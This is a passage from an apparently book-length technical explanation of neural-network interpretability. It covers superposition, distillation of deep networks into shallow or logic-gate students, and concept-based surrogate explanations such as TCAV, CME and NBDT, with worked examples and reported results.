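A feature here is a property of the input that the activations record, such as the presence of a dog. Training could give every feature its own unit, and the rotation experiment suggests that it sometimes does. But a layer may have to store more features than it has units. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store the extra features as overlapping directions.

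Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks, which compress a list of features x into fewer hidden units h and then try to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The second line takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, adds a bias and replaces negative results with 0.

Suppose a layer has two units but must record whether a photograph contains a dog, a bicycle or a lamp. It can give the three features directions 120 degrees apart:

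dog = (1, 0)

bicycle = (−1/2, √3/2)

lamp = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The units here pass on their totals unchanged, so they can be negative, and the biases b are zero. If the photograph contains only a bicycle, the activations are (−1/2, √3/2). Someone who looks only at unit 1 sees −1/2 and cannot tell whether the photograph shows a bicycle or a lamp. Reading along the three feature directions gives

dog: (−1/2)(1) + (√3/2)(0) = −1/2

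bicycle: (−1/2)(−1/2) + (√3/2)(√3/2) = 1

lamp: (−1/2)(−1/2) + (√3/2)(−√3/2) = −1/2

ReLU changes the two negative readings to 0, which leaves exactly the right answer.

If a dog appears beside the bicycle, the activations become (1/2, √3/2). The readings are now 1/2 for the dog, 1/2 for the bicycle and −1 for the lamp, so the network still detects the right two objects, but at half strength. In general, each reading is the feature's own strength minus half the sum of the other two strengths. If all three objects are present, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activations as for a photograph with none of them, so every later layer produces the same output for both photographs.

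This arrangement is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each of the three objects appears in half of all photographs, independently of the others, half of the photographs contain at least two. If each appears in 5%, about 13.5% of photographs contain exactly one object and only 0.7% contain more than one.

Elhage and colleagues explain why training would arrive at such an arrangement by comparing two costs. For a network without ReLU, the reconstruction error behaves like

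Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum is the cost of failing to store features. The second is the cost of interference, which arises when one feature shows up in the reading of another. Give all three features an importance of 1. The triangle stores everything, but each of its six ordered pairs has an overlap of −1/2, so it costs 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. Giving two features a unit each and dropping the third costs only 1.

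When only one feature is present at a time, ReLU removes the negative overlaps, so the triangle's error falls to 0, while dropping a feature still gives an error of 1.

Trained networks with two hidden units and five input features of unequal importance stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

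Layers with hundreds of units have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features along directions from reading them out with weighted sums, and proves that both are possible for exponentially many features if only a few are active at once.

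### What a tree makes of the two units

The table shows what a tree that tests one unit at a time has to work with in the example.

| Objects in the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Lamp | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Dog and bicycle | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dog and lamp | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Bicycle and lamp | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the network answers yes whenever there is a bicycle. Written in terms of the objects, the surrogate needs a single test. In terms of the units, it needs two:

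1. Is unit 2 above 0.5? If so, answer yes. If not, go to test 2.
2. Is unit 1 below −0.75? If so, answer yes. If not, answer no.

This tree is right in seven of the eight cases and wrong when all three objects are present. Only photographs with a bicycle and no lamp pass test 1, and only those with a bicycle, a lamp and no dog pass test 2. Neither test matches a concept that people would choose, and nothing in the tree shows that together they amount to "bicycle".

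Real features also vary in strength. Suppose the network answers yes when its reading along the bicycle direction is positive. In terms of the units, this condition is

h₂ > h₁/√3

which is a slanted line, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase. The next layer of a network needs only one unit with weights −1/2 and √3/2.

A linear surrogate like the one Das and Rad describe can learn these two weights, so it avoids the staircase. But the weights together describe a direction, and somebody still has to find out that the direction means "bicycle". They don't explain the bicycle in terms of two simpler things, so the −1/2 doesn't mean that whatever unit 1 stands for counts against bicycles.

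### Does superposition occur in real networks?

Elhage and colleagues trained their small networks on artificial data designed to have many rare features, and they called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. They also could not settle on a definition of a feature. The one they had in mind was a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own unit, which is hard to check in a network of ordinary size.

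Much of the later evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a 2024 study that applied them to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and recovered millions of interpretable features, far more than the model has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* treats this as direct evidence of superposition, on the grounds that so many directions in so few dimensions must be nearly perpendicular.

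That conclusion is too strong. So many directions cannot all be exactly perpendicular, but some could lie close together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that related features do. In a fairly small set of features that people had also rated, the angles between directions reflected how the meanings are related. If so, only part of the overlap is interference, and the rest is useful information. The conclusion above also assumes that the model uses every direction in the dictionary, but researchers partly choose the dictionary's size.

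*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. It reports that many of the recovered features have a much clearer single meaning than individual units do, and that experiments have shown that some of these features influence what a model does. The evidence that single units make poor inputs is therefore stronger than the evidence that superposition is the reason. Even a layer with enough units to give each feature its own could spread each feature over many units, as in the rotated AlexNet, and a tree that tests single units would do no better there.

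Theory suggests that a layer may not store some features at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that narrow toy networks stored some features and dropped others even when all were equally important, while wide ones stored them all. An analyst searching a layer for a list of concepts therefore can't assume that all of them are there.

### Units that do have clear meanings

Individual units are easiest to interpret in image networks. Some well-studied units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, detect curves. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found units that match the concept "tree" both in a network that classifies scenes and in one that generates them, although nobody had taught either network what a tree is. But Elhage and colleagues say that units with one clear meaning are rare in large language models.

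Their small networks suggest one reason for the mixture. As features became rarer, the least important ones shared space first, while the most important kept a unit's worth of space to themselves for longer. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. If real networks do the same, a unit's meanings will often be things that seldom appear in the same image or sentence, which would help explain why they look unrelated.

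If someone explains the AlexNet for places with a tree built from all 256 units, the tree will test whichever unit best separates the classes, whether or not anyone can say what that unit detects. Using only the 194 units that raters understood avoids this problem, but the tree may then miss something the network relies on in the other 62.

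## What does compressing a deep network into a shallow one explain?

By training shallow networks to imitate deep ones, researchers have learned a good deal about whether networks need depth, but much less about how any particular network reaches its answers. The survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) nevertheless lists distillation into a shallow network among the ways to extract a network's knowledge "in an understandable form". A shallow network may seem easier to understand than a deep one because it has fewer hidden units, or only one layer of them.

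Model compression began as a way to save computation. Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced it in 2006 and applied it to ensembles, which are collections of models that predict jointly. An ensemble is often more accurate than any of its members, but it is slow because every member has to process every input. The researchers ran unlabeled data through an ensemble, recorded its scores and trained one neural network to reproduce them. According to Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), that network could have a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensemble and was often just as accurate.

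### Soft targets and temperature

A label gives only the right class, but a teacher network's output also ranks the wrong ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good network is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but far less likely to mistake for a carrot. A student network that learns these small probabilities also learns which things look alike.

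The difficulty is that the probabilities can be too small to influence training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the network's class scores z, called logits, by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher sees a photograph of a dog and computes logits of 30 for "dog", 20 for "cat" and 10 for "car".

| Class | Label | Teacher's output at T = 1 | Teacher's output at T = 10 |
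|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.665 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.245 |
| Car | 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.090 |

At the usual temperature of 1, the soft target is almost the same as the label. At 10, the loss is noticeably higher if the student assigns a dog no more probability of being a cat than of being a car. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then uses a temperature of 1 after training. Hinton and colleagues usually add a second, smaller term to the loss that rewards predicting the correct label.

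Very high temperatures have a simple effect. If v stands for the teacher's logits and p for its softened probabilities, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. For small a, exp(a) is close to 1 + a. So if there are N classes and both sets of logits average zero, the slope is approximately

(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (NT²)

Training then pushes each of the student's logits towards the teacher's, as if it were minimising the squared difference between them.

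Hinton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A network with two hidden layers of 800 units made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone, but 74 when it also learned from the teacher's soft targets. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student's bias for "3" was then much too low, but after they raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the 1,010 test 3s. It presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

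Soft targets carry a lot of information about the function that the teacher computes, but none about how the teacher computes it. A soft target can show that a certain 2 resembles a 3, but not which strokes are responsible. The student is also no easier to understand than the teacher, because it still has about 1.3 million weights, compared with the teacher's 2.4 million, in the same number of layers.

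### Ba and Caruana's shallow students

Ba and Caruana wanted to know why deep networks are more accurate than shallow ones. Deep networks might compute functions that shallow ones cannot, or they might only be easier to train. To find out, they trained networks with a single hidden layer to imitate deep ones. Such a student computes

g(x) = βf(Wx)

where W holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, f is the activation curve and β holds the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. Training minimises the average squared difference between g(x) and the teacher's logits.

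Ba and Caruana trained the student to match the teacher's logits rather than its probabilities, because converting logits to probabilities loses information. Logits of (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10) produce identical probabilities, but they argue that a teacher that computes such different numbers is processing the two cases differently. Matching logits also produced better students than the other losses they tried.

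A shallow network needs a very wide hidden layer to have as many parameters as a deep one, and training such a layer took weeks. A linear bottleneck sped up training by replacing the table of weights W with the product of two smaller tables, UV. With 1,845 inputs and 400,000 hidden units, W would contain 738 million weights. With a bottleneck of 250 linear units, U and V together contain about 100 million. The bottleneck adds no real depth, because multiplying U by V after training gives a single table again.

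The first test was to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, in the TIMIT collection of recordings. Each input describes 15 successive moments by the energy in 40 frequency bands, the total energy, and how quickly these change. The teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks. Ba and Caruana had no extra recordings for the student, so they reused the 1.1 million training examples and replaced the labels with the average of the nine networks' logits.

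| Model | Learned from | Phone error |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Labels | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | Labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Teacher | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Teacher | 20.0% |
| Convolutional network | Labels | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks (the teacher) | Labels | 18.5% |

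The small student had no more parameters than the ordinary deep network and slightly outperformed it. Its weakness when trained on labels therefore came from the training, not from a lack of depth. Using fifty times as many units did not help a shallow network trained on labels, but it brought the student's accuracy close to that of a single convolutional network. That larger student had about 180 million parameters, compared with 13 million for the convolutional network and 125 million for the ensemble, and was still less accurate than the ensemble. Ba and Caruana attribute the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabeled data. In a separate experiment, students kept improving as their teachers did, so the shallow networks had probably not reached the limit of what they could represent.

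The second test was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where Ba and Caruana could add a million unlabeled images to the 50,000 in the training set. Networks without convolution did badly at any depth, so they gave the students one convolutional layer to extract features. The best student had an error of 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for a similar network trained on labels and 11.0% for its teacher, an ensemble of four networks.

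Ba and Caruana conclude that depth may make learning easier without always being essential. An anonymous NIPS referee for *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* asked them to limit the claim to the function their deep network had learned, and they did. Another objected that the main finding was not new, because mathematicians had already proved that one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any decision boundary. This referee argued that deep networks are strong because they make better use of limited data. The experiments are compatible with that view, since every successful shallow student needed a deep network to teach it.

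### Photographs need several layers of convolution

Caruana and other researchers later acknowledged that the CIFAR-10 result was less convincing than the one for speech. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) point out that the student was about 30 times as large as a single teacher network. (They count 2.1 million parameters in the teacher network, but the original table gives only about 35,000.) The teachers were also several percentage points behind the best networks of the time.

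Urban and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better teacher and smaller students. They trained 129 deep networks and combined 16 of them into an ensemble that classified 93.8% of test images correctly. A student might fail only because its settings were poor, so they used an automatic search to choose the layer sizes and learning rates for each kind of student.

| Layers in the student | Accuracy with 1 million parameters | With 10 million | With 31.6 million |
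|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The convolutional students also have one ordinary hidden layer. Extra layers hardly help students without convolution, but extra convolutional layers help more than extra parameters do. The smallest student with two convolutional layers is more accurate than the largest with one. Distillation reduces the need for depth somewhat. At 10 million parameters, it raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for students with one convolutional layer and by 0.8 for those with four.

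So the answer to Ba and Caruana's question depends on the task. *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that shallow networks without convolution do better than deep convolutional ones at estimating the average colour of an image. That is unsurprising, since an average is a weighted sum of the pixels.

### Exact copies that are very wide

Urban and colleagues limited the size of their student networks. Without a limit, a shallow network can copy a deep one exactly. *From Deep to Shallow* (2017) proves that a single hidden layer of units slightly more general than ReLUs can do this for any deep ReLU network, but the number of units needed grows rapidly as layers are removed.

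In *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, Villani and Schoots (2023) show how to copy a deep ReLU network into one with three hidden layers, and they call the copy transparent. Their method, like REALM, relies on the regions of inputs within which a ReLU network computes a weighted sum.

1. The first layer has a unit for each boundary between regions. The unit outputs 0 if the input lies on one particular side.
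2. The second layer has a unit for each region. It adds up the units for that region's boundaries, so it outputs 0 only if the input lies inside.
3. The third layer computes the weighted sums of all the regions and subtracts infinity times the matching second-layer unit. Only the sum for the correct region survives.

The copy has 100% fidelity, and for any input an analyst can look up the weighted sum that applies. But with p regions and m outputs, the third layer needs 2pm units. A network with 30 hidden units has about a billion possible on/off patterns. Most of them usually correspond to no input, but if 10,000 do occur and there are ten classes, the copy's third layer needs 200,000 units. If the inputs are images, each of the 10,000 weighted sums would also assign a weight to every pixel.

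### Why a shallow student is still opaque

The shallow student network takes the same pixels or sound energies as its deep teacher, so compression does not change the input features. The student is also still a neural network rather than a simple rule. In Ba and Caruana's smaller speech student, the score for one phone is a sum over 8,000 hidden units, each of which depends on 1,845 inputs.

Training also does not give the student's hidden units any meaning. The loss compares only the student's outputs with the teacher's, so any hidden units that produce the right logits are equally good. The student's representation is as likely as the teacher's to be spread across many units, for the same reasons that single units in a deep network are poor inputs for a tree.

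"Compressed", "shallow" and "understandable" are three separate properties. Hinton and colleagues' student network for digits is smaller than its teacher but just as deep. Ba and Caruana's student network for photographs is shallower than its teacher but, by the later count, about eight times as large as the whole ensemble. Neither student is understandable. Engineers gain speed from a shallow student, because a computer with enough parallel processors can run a wide layer in a single step but has to run successive layers one after another.

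### Can people look at a single layer of filters?

A single hidden layer can arguably at least be inspected. Each unit has one weight per input, so an image network's units can be displayed as pictures, like the filters in Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree. Units in the later layers of a deep network can't be displayed this directly, because they combine other units rather than pixels.

The pictures are real information, but they show what each unit responds to and not what the units do together. Take three ReLU units that all receive the same measurement x, and suppose the network's output is

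ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

The network's output is 1 when x is 1, falls to 0 when x reaches 2, and stays there as x grows, because the three terms cancel. The network therefore detects values of x near 1, which no single unit does. Each unit responds more strongly the larger x becomes (once x passes 0, 1 or 2), so someone who inspects them one at a time would expect the output to depend on whether x is large. A reader can work out the combined effect of three units on paper, but nobody could do this for 8,000 units and 1,845 inputs.

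A soft decision tree limits this problem because it uses only the filters on one path for each answer, whereas a shallow network adds up the outputs of all its units.

On photographs, the networks whose filters can all be displayed are also the least faithful to their teachers. Urban and colleagues' best student with one hidden layer and no convolution classified 70.2% of images correctly, while its teacher classified 93.8% correctly, so the two disagree on at least 23.6% of images. Adding a convolutional layer improves accuracy, but then only the small filters in that layer can be displayed directly. In Ba and Caruana's version, another 30,000 units, which can't be displayed this way, combine the filters' responses.

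### Students that predict well but differently

Ba and Caruana report error rates, which don't determine the students' fidelity. On CIFAR-10, errors of 14.2% and 11.0% are compatible with any fidelity between 74.8% and 96.8%.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured agreement between student and teacher directly in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They first gave the student the same design as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. With a small network for handwritten digits and several hundred thousand training images, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a much deeper network, and photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed far below that even after the researchers added artificial images. They largely blame the training procedure, because the student failed to match the teacher even on the images it was trained on.

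The same experiment shows why engineers may not mind if a student agrees imperfectly with its teacher. With few training images, the ResNet student was more accurate than its teacher, and it became less accurate as agreement improved. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, however, better agreement brought slightly better accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that closer agreement went with a larger benefit from distillation, but agreement always fell short of 100%.

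Engineers now also use distillation to make small language models from large ones. Two models rarely write the same answer, so *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares answers by their shared wording and the similarity of their sentence embeddings. On mathematical reasoning and instruction following, distilled students matched their teachers more closely than did students only fine-tuned on example answers. But how closely a student matched its teacher was only weakly related to how well it performed, and the relation was not statistically significant.

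A small language model may therefore solve the same problems as a large one in a different way, so findings about how the small model works may not apply to the large one. The small model is not easy to analyze either, as the experiment with formulas in Qwen2.5-1.5B showed.

### Students made of logic gates

Distillation can also produce a student that is easier to read. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, use students built from logic gates such as AND and OR. They note that standard ways to shrink a network, such as removing weights or storing them less precisely, do not make it more interpretable.

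Their student has three parts. The first turns each continuous column of a table into yes/no conditions by comparing it with learned thresholds. The second consists of layers of gates, each of which combines two conditions or the results of earlier gates. The third counts how many of the gates connected to each class are on and predicts the class with the highest count.

Gates cannot be adjusted in small steps, so during training each one is a weighted mixture of several possible operations on several possible inputs. Training alternates between choosing the operations and choosing the connections, and afterward each gate keeps only the operation and inputs with the largest weights. The signal that guides these choices weakens as it passes back through the layers. Suh and Jha expected soft targets to help because they provide more information at the output than a label does.

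They tested this on 20 tabular data sets, mostly with a small network of 128-unit hidden layers as the teacher. They tried four versions of distillation, and the table shows the most accurate one for each of five data sets. Choosing the best version by its test results makes distillation look somewhat better than it is. Accuracy is averaged over classes, and an operation is a single step such as a comparison, a gate or an addition.

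| Data set | Teacher | Gates trained on labels | Distilled gates | Operations in distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% | 210 |
| Liver | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% | 66 |
| Diabetes | 94.9% | 84.3% | 86.1% | 42 |
| Hepatitis C | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 61 |
| Letter | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 252 |

Across all the data sets and versions, the distilled students use between 9 and 1,908 operations, which a chip would need between 211 and about 182,000 elementary gates to carry out. A person could follow the smallest students by hand, but not the largest.

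Suh and Jha trace one decision through a student for hepatitis C that uses only four of the 12 columns. The student classifies a patient as diseased by a count of 8 to 7. The conditions for that decision include alkaline phosphatase above 40.62 units per litre, aspartate aminotransferase of at most 55.09 and gamma-glutamyl transferase of at most 36.22. A liver specialist could ask why low levels of the last two enzymes count towards disease here, when high levels are the usual warning sign.

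The objection would apply to the student, but not necessarily to the teacher. Suh and Jha discard the teacher after training and do not report how often the two models agree. On Letter, the models' accuracies imply that they disagree on at least a fifth of cases, averaged over the letters. On Heart, the student is more accurate than the teacher, so it cannot be an exact copy.

The inputs to this student's gates are named blood tests, and Suh and Jha did not try images or text. If the inputs were pixels, even a student with nine operations would be no more informative than the loan tree without its feature names.

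## Can human concepts replace the missing inputs?

In the wolf study, LIME lacked a program that could detect snow in any photograph. A concept model is such a program, a small classifier that detects one named concept, such as "snow" or "striped", in a network's activations. With a set of concept models, an analyst can give a surrogate named inputs even if the network receives pixels. This approach, which Schwalbe describes, has two stages.

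1. Train the concept models. People collect examples with and without each concept. The analyst runs them through the network, records the activations in one layer and fits a classifier to them.
2. Fit the surrogate. The analyst runs the network and the concept models on a larger set of inputs, then fits a tree or a list of rules that predicts the network's outputs from the concepts.

For example, a layer with three units might produce the activations 0.9, 0.2 and 1.4 for a photograph of a zebra. Each concept model multiplies these activations by its weights, adds up the results and a bias, and outputs yes if the total is positive.

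| Concept | Weights | Bias | Total | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 1, −1, 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Four legs | 0.5, 2, 0 | −0.5 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Spotted | −1, 1, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

The surrogate receives only the last column. A tree fitted to the network's answers on thousands of photographs might contain a path that labels anything with stripes and four legs a zebra. A reader can see that a tiger would also pass both tests, and can check whether the network makes that mistake.

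An analyst could instead train a stripe detector on the photographs, without using the network. Reading stripes from the activations at least shows that the layer holds this information, though not that the later layers use it.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test whether the later layers respond to a concept. The weights of a linear concept model define a direction in activation space. Scaling these weights to length 1 gives the concept activation vector v. For "striped" in the example, v is (2/3, −2/3, 1/3).

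Let a be the activations for an image x, and let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network computes for "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the rate at which it changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = lim (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε approaches 0

∇h(a) lists the slope of the score with respect to each unit. If the slopes are 2, 0.5 and 1, the sensitivity is 4/3 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, so a step of 0.03 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.04. The method, called TCAV, repeats this calculation for every zebra image and reports the share with a positive sensitivity.

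Any set of images, even a random one, produces some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept model many times, typically 500, with different random images as counterexamples. They accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In tests on two Google image networks, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

A concept vector captures whatever its examples have in common, which may be more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. The vector also depends on the training run. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that a score based on a single vector can have high variance, because TCAV counts each image as 0 or 1 however small its sensitivity is. Averaging over several vectors reduces this variance but takes more computation.

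TCAV gives one number for each concept and class, so it is not a surrogate. A high score for stripes does not show whether the network needs stripes to predict the class or could predict it from a mane instead. An analyst has to fit a model to the concepts jointly to find out.

### Trees and linear models over concepts

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, carry out both stages and measure fidelity. For each concept, their program trains a concept model on each layer and keeps the model with the fewest errors. It then fits a decision tree or a linear classifier (logistic regression) to the network's outputs.

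They tried this on two networks for simple drawings, one that identified shape and one that identified the combination of shape and size. With concept labels for only 100 drawings, the concept models predicted the concepts relevant to each network's task well and irrelevant ones, such as position, badly. A third network identified 200 species of birds in photographs that people had labeled with 112 yes/no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

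| Task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape and size | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Bird species | 82.7% | 70.8% | 74.4% |

The first two tasks are easy for this method because the researchers defined the classes by the concepts. Once a concept model has identified the shape, the tree for the shape task only has to repeat it. Even on these tasks, poor concept models can make a surrogate much less faithful. When the researchers identified the concepts with Net2Vec, an older method that uses a single layer, fidelity fell to 24.5% and 38.3%.

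The concept models got at least four concepts wrong on a quarter of the bird test photographs. This could mean that the concept models were poor or that the original network did not rely on these concepts. Kazhdan and colleagues favour the second explanation. They compared the surrogate with a network that other researchers had trained to predict the concepts and then to predict the species from the concepts alone. That network got 75.7% of species right, compared with 82.7% for the original network. They conclude that the original network must also use information outside the list of concepts. The comparison supports this, though better concept predictors might narrow the gap.

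A linear classifier given the true concept labels instead of predicted ones identified 96.4% of species, and it did almost as well with only the 32 most important concepts. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that the network could improve by learning these concepts properly. But the labels came from a cleaned-up set that gives every photograph of a species the labels that most photographs of that species had. A bird facing away from the camera still has a label for the colour of its breast, so the labels contain information about the species that isn't visible in the photograph.

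### Rules about where the parts are

A list of concepts that are present or absent cannot describe how they are arranged. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) uses a classification task that depends only on arrangement. Its generated pictures show faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their proper places or mixed up. Every picture contains the same parts, so a tree that tests only for their presence can't separate the two classes.

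Their concept models therefore run at each position in a layer and mark where they detect an eye, a nose or a mouth. A program then compares the centres of the marked areas to work out which parts are above or to the left of others. It counts part A as above part B only if A is higher and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance.

The surrogate comes from inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. The rules can refer to objects and the relations between them. The search starts from one positive example, builds the most specific rule that covers it, and looks for a more general version. It then removes the examples that this rule covers and starts again. The researchers used 100 pictures, 50 from each predicted class, chosen because the network's confidence was closest to the boundary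 between the classes. For the network VGG16 they obtained a rule that amounts to this:

A picture is a face if it contains a nose, a mouth below the nose, and another part above the nose.

Rabold and colleagues' rules for three networks agreed with the networks' outputs on 99.05% to 99.75% of 1,998 pictures. But each network was right on more than 99% of the pictures, so a rule stating how the researchers had built the proper faces would also agree with it more than 99% of the time, whatever the network relied on. The high agreement is therefore weaker evidence about how the networks work than it seems. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their chosen concepts match the features the networks use. They also call for a study of whether people understand the rules.

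### Concepts found by clustering

If analysts do not know which concepts to label, they can have a program group similar activations and then inspect the groups. One such method, ACE, cuts images into patches, clusters the patches' activations and treats each cluster's centre as a concept vector.

Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, turned clusters into a complete surrogate. They cluster the activations of several layers separately. For each layer, the surrogate predicts a class from the clusters k that an image x belongs to:

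p(class | x) = Σₖ p(class | cluster k) · p(cluster k | x)

The first factor is the mix of classes among the training images in the cluster. The surrogate then averages the layers' predictions. With four layers and 15 clusters in each, it agreed with a network on 92.3% of small photographs in ten classes. On photographs in 20 broader and more varied classes, it agreed on only 61%, with a network that was right only 59% of the time.

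The rule is easy to follow, but its inputs are "cluster 4" and "cluster 11". Liu and Arık show the images nearest to each centre and leave viewers to name the cluster. One cluster from a late layer contains horses' bodies facing the same way, which is easy to describe. Another, from an early layer, groups a cat with a frog because they have similar outlines and greyish-green colours.

Neural-backed decision trees cluster the classes instead. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, replace a network's last layer with a tree, as follows.

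1. Take the list of weights that the last layer uses for each class. These lists become the leaves.
2. Join the most similar classes or groups of classes step by step until a single tree connects them all. Each internal node gets the average of the weight lists below it.
3. To classify an image, multiply its activations by the weights of each node's children and convert the results into probabilities. Then multiply the probabilities along each path and choose the leaf with the highest product.

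The nodes have no names at this point, so the program looks up the classes below each node in WordNet, a large hierarchy of English nouns, and takes the closest term that covers them all. A node above "dog" and "cat" is named "mammal". But Wan and colleagues found many groups that WordNet has no noun for, such as a pencil and a wire, which are both cylindrical, or a fish and a boat, which both appear in water.

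They also tested how well the names fit. They gave the node named "animal or vehicle" photographs of 71 kinds of animal and vehicle that the network had never seen. It sorted 74.8% correctly, compared with 66.1% for the ordinary network, but a reader who takes the name literally will be wrong about a quarter of these photographs.

Wan and colleagues report their tree's accuracy but not its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network. After they trained the network further to suit the tree, the tree was about as accurate as the original network. Without this training, the tree classified 61.9% of images correctly on a 100-class dataset and the network 75.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 14% of images. The accurate tree therefore describes the retrained network rather than the original.

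In one survey, people saw three images and tried to pick the one that the model had misclassified. They were right 237 times out of 600 when shown the tree's named decisions (except the last one), and 87 times when shown heat maps that highlight important pixels. Guessing would have given about 200. In another survey, the images were so blurred that people had to rely on the models, and 312 of 600 responses followed the tree's prediction although it was right only 30% of the time. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but it could equally mean that words such as "animal, mammal, cat" persuade people whether or not the prediction is correct.

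### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a network in which one part predicts named concepts and another part predicts the class from those predictions alone. Koh and other researchers named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The network that Kazhdan and colleagues used for comparison on the birds was of this type.

Training fits each score to the label for its named concept and the final answer to the class label. A user can then correct a concept by hand, for example from "black wing" to "brown wing", and see whether the predicted species changes.

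Extraction describes an existing network, while a bottleneck model replaces it. A bottleneck model therefore fits Rudin's proposal to train a readable model directly, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain the existing network. It also needs concept labels for all its training data, while CME needs labels for only part of the data.

The two approaches can be combined. Schwalbe describes a method that trains a bottleneck model on another network's outputs, without access to that network's activations. The bottleneck model is then a surrogate, so its fidelity matters as much as that of any surrogate tree.

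### Is the list of concepts complete?

A surrogate can use only the concepts on its list. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a network's performance the list can account for. They train a small network to convert the concept scores back into activations, feed these into the remaining layers of the original network, and record the accuracy. The completeness score is

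η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network classifies inputs into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy, and using the concepts alone gives 70% accuracy. Random guessing gives 10%, so the completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75.

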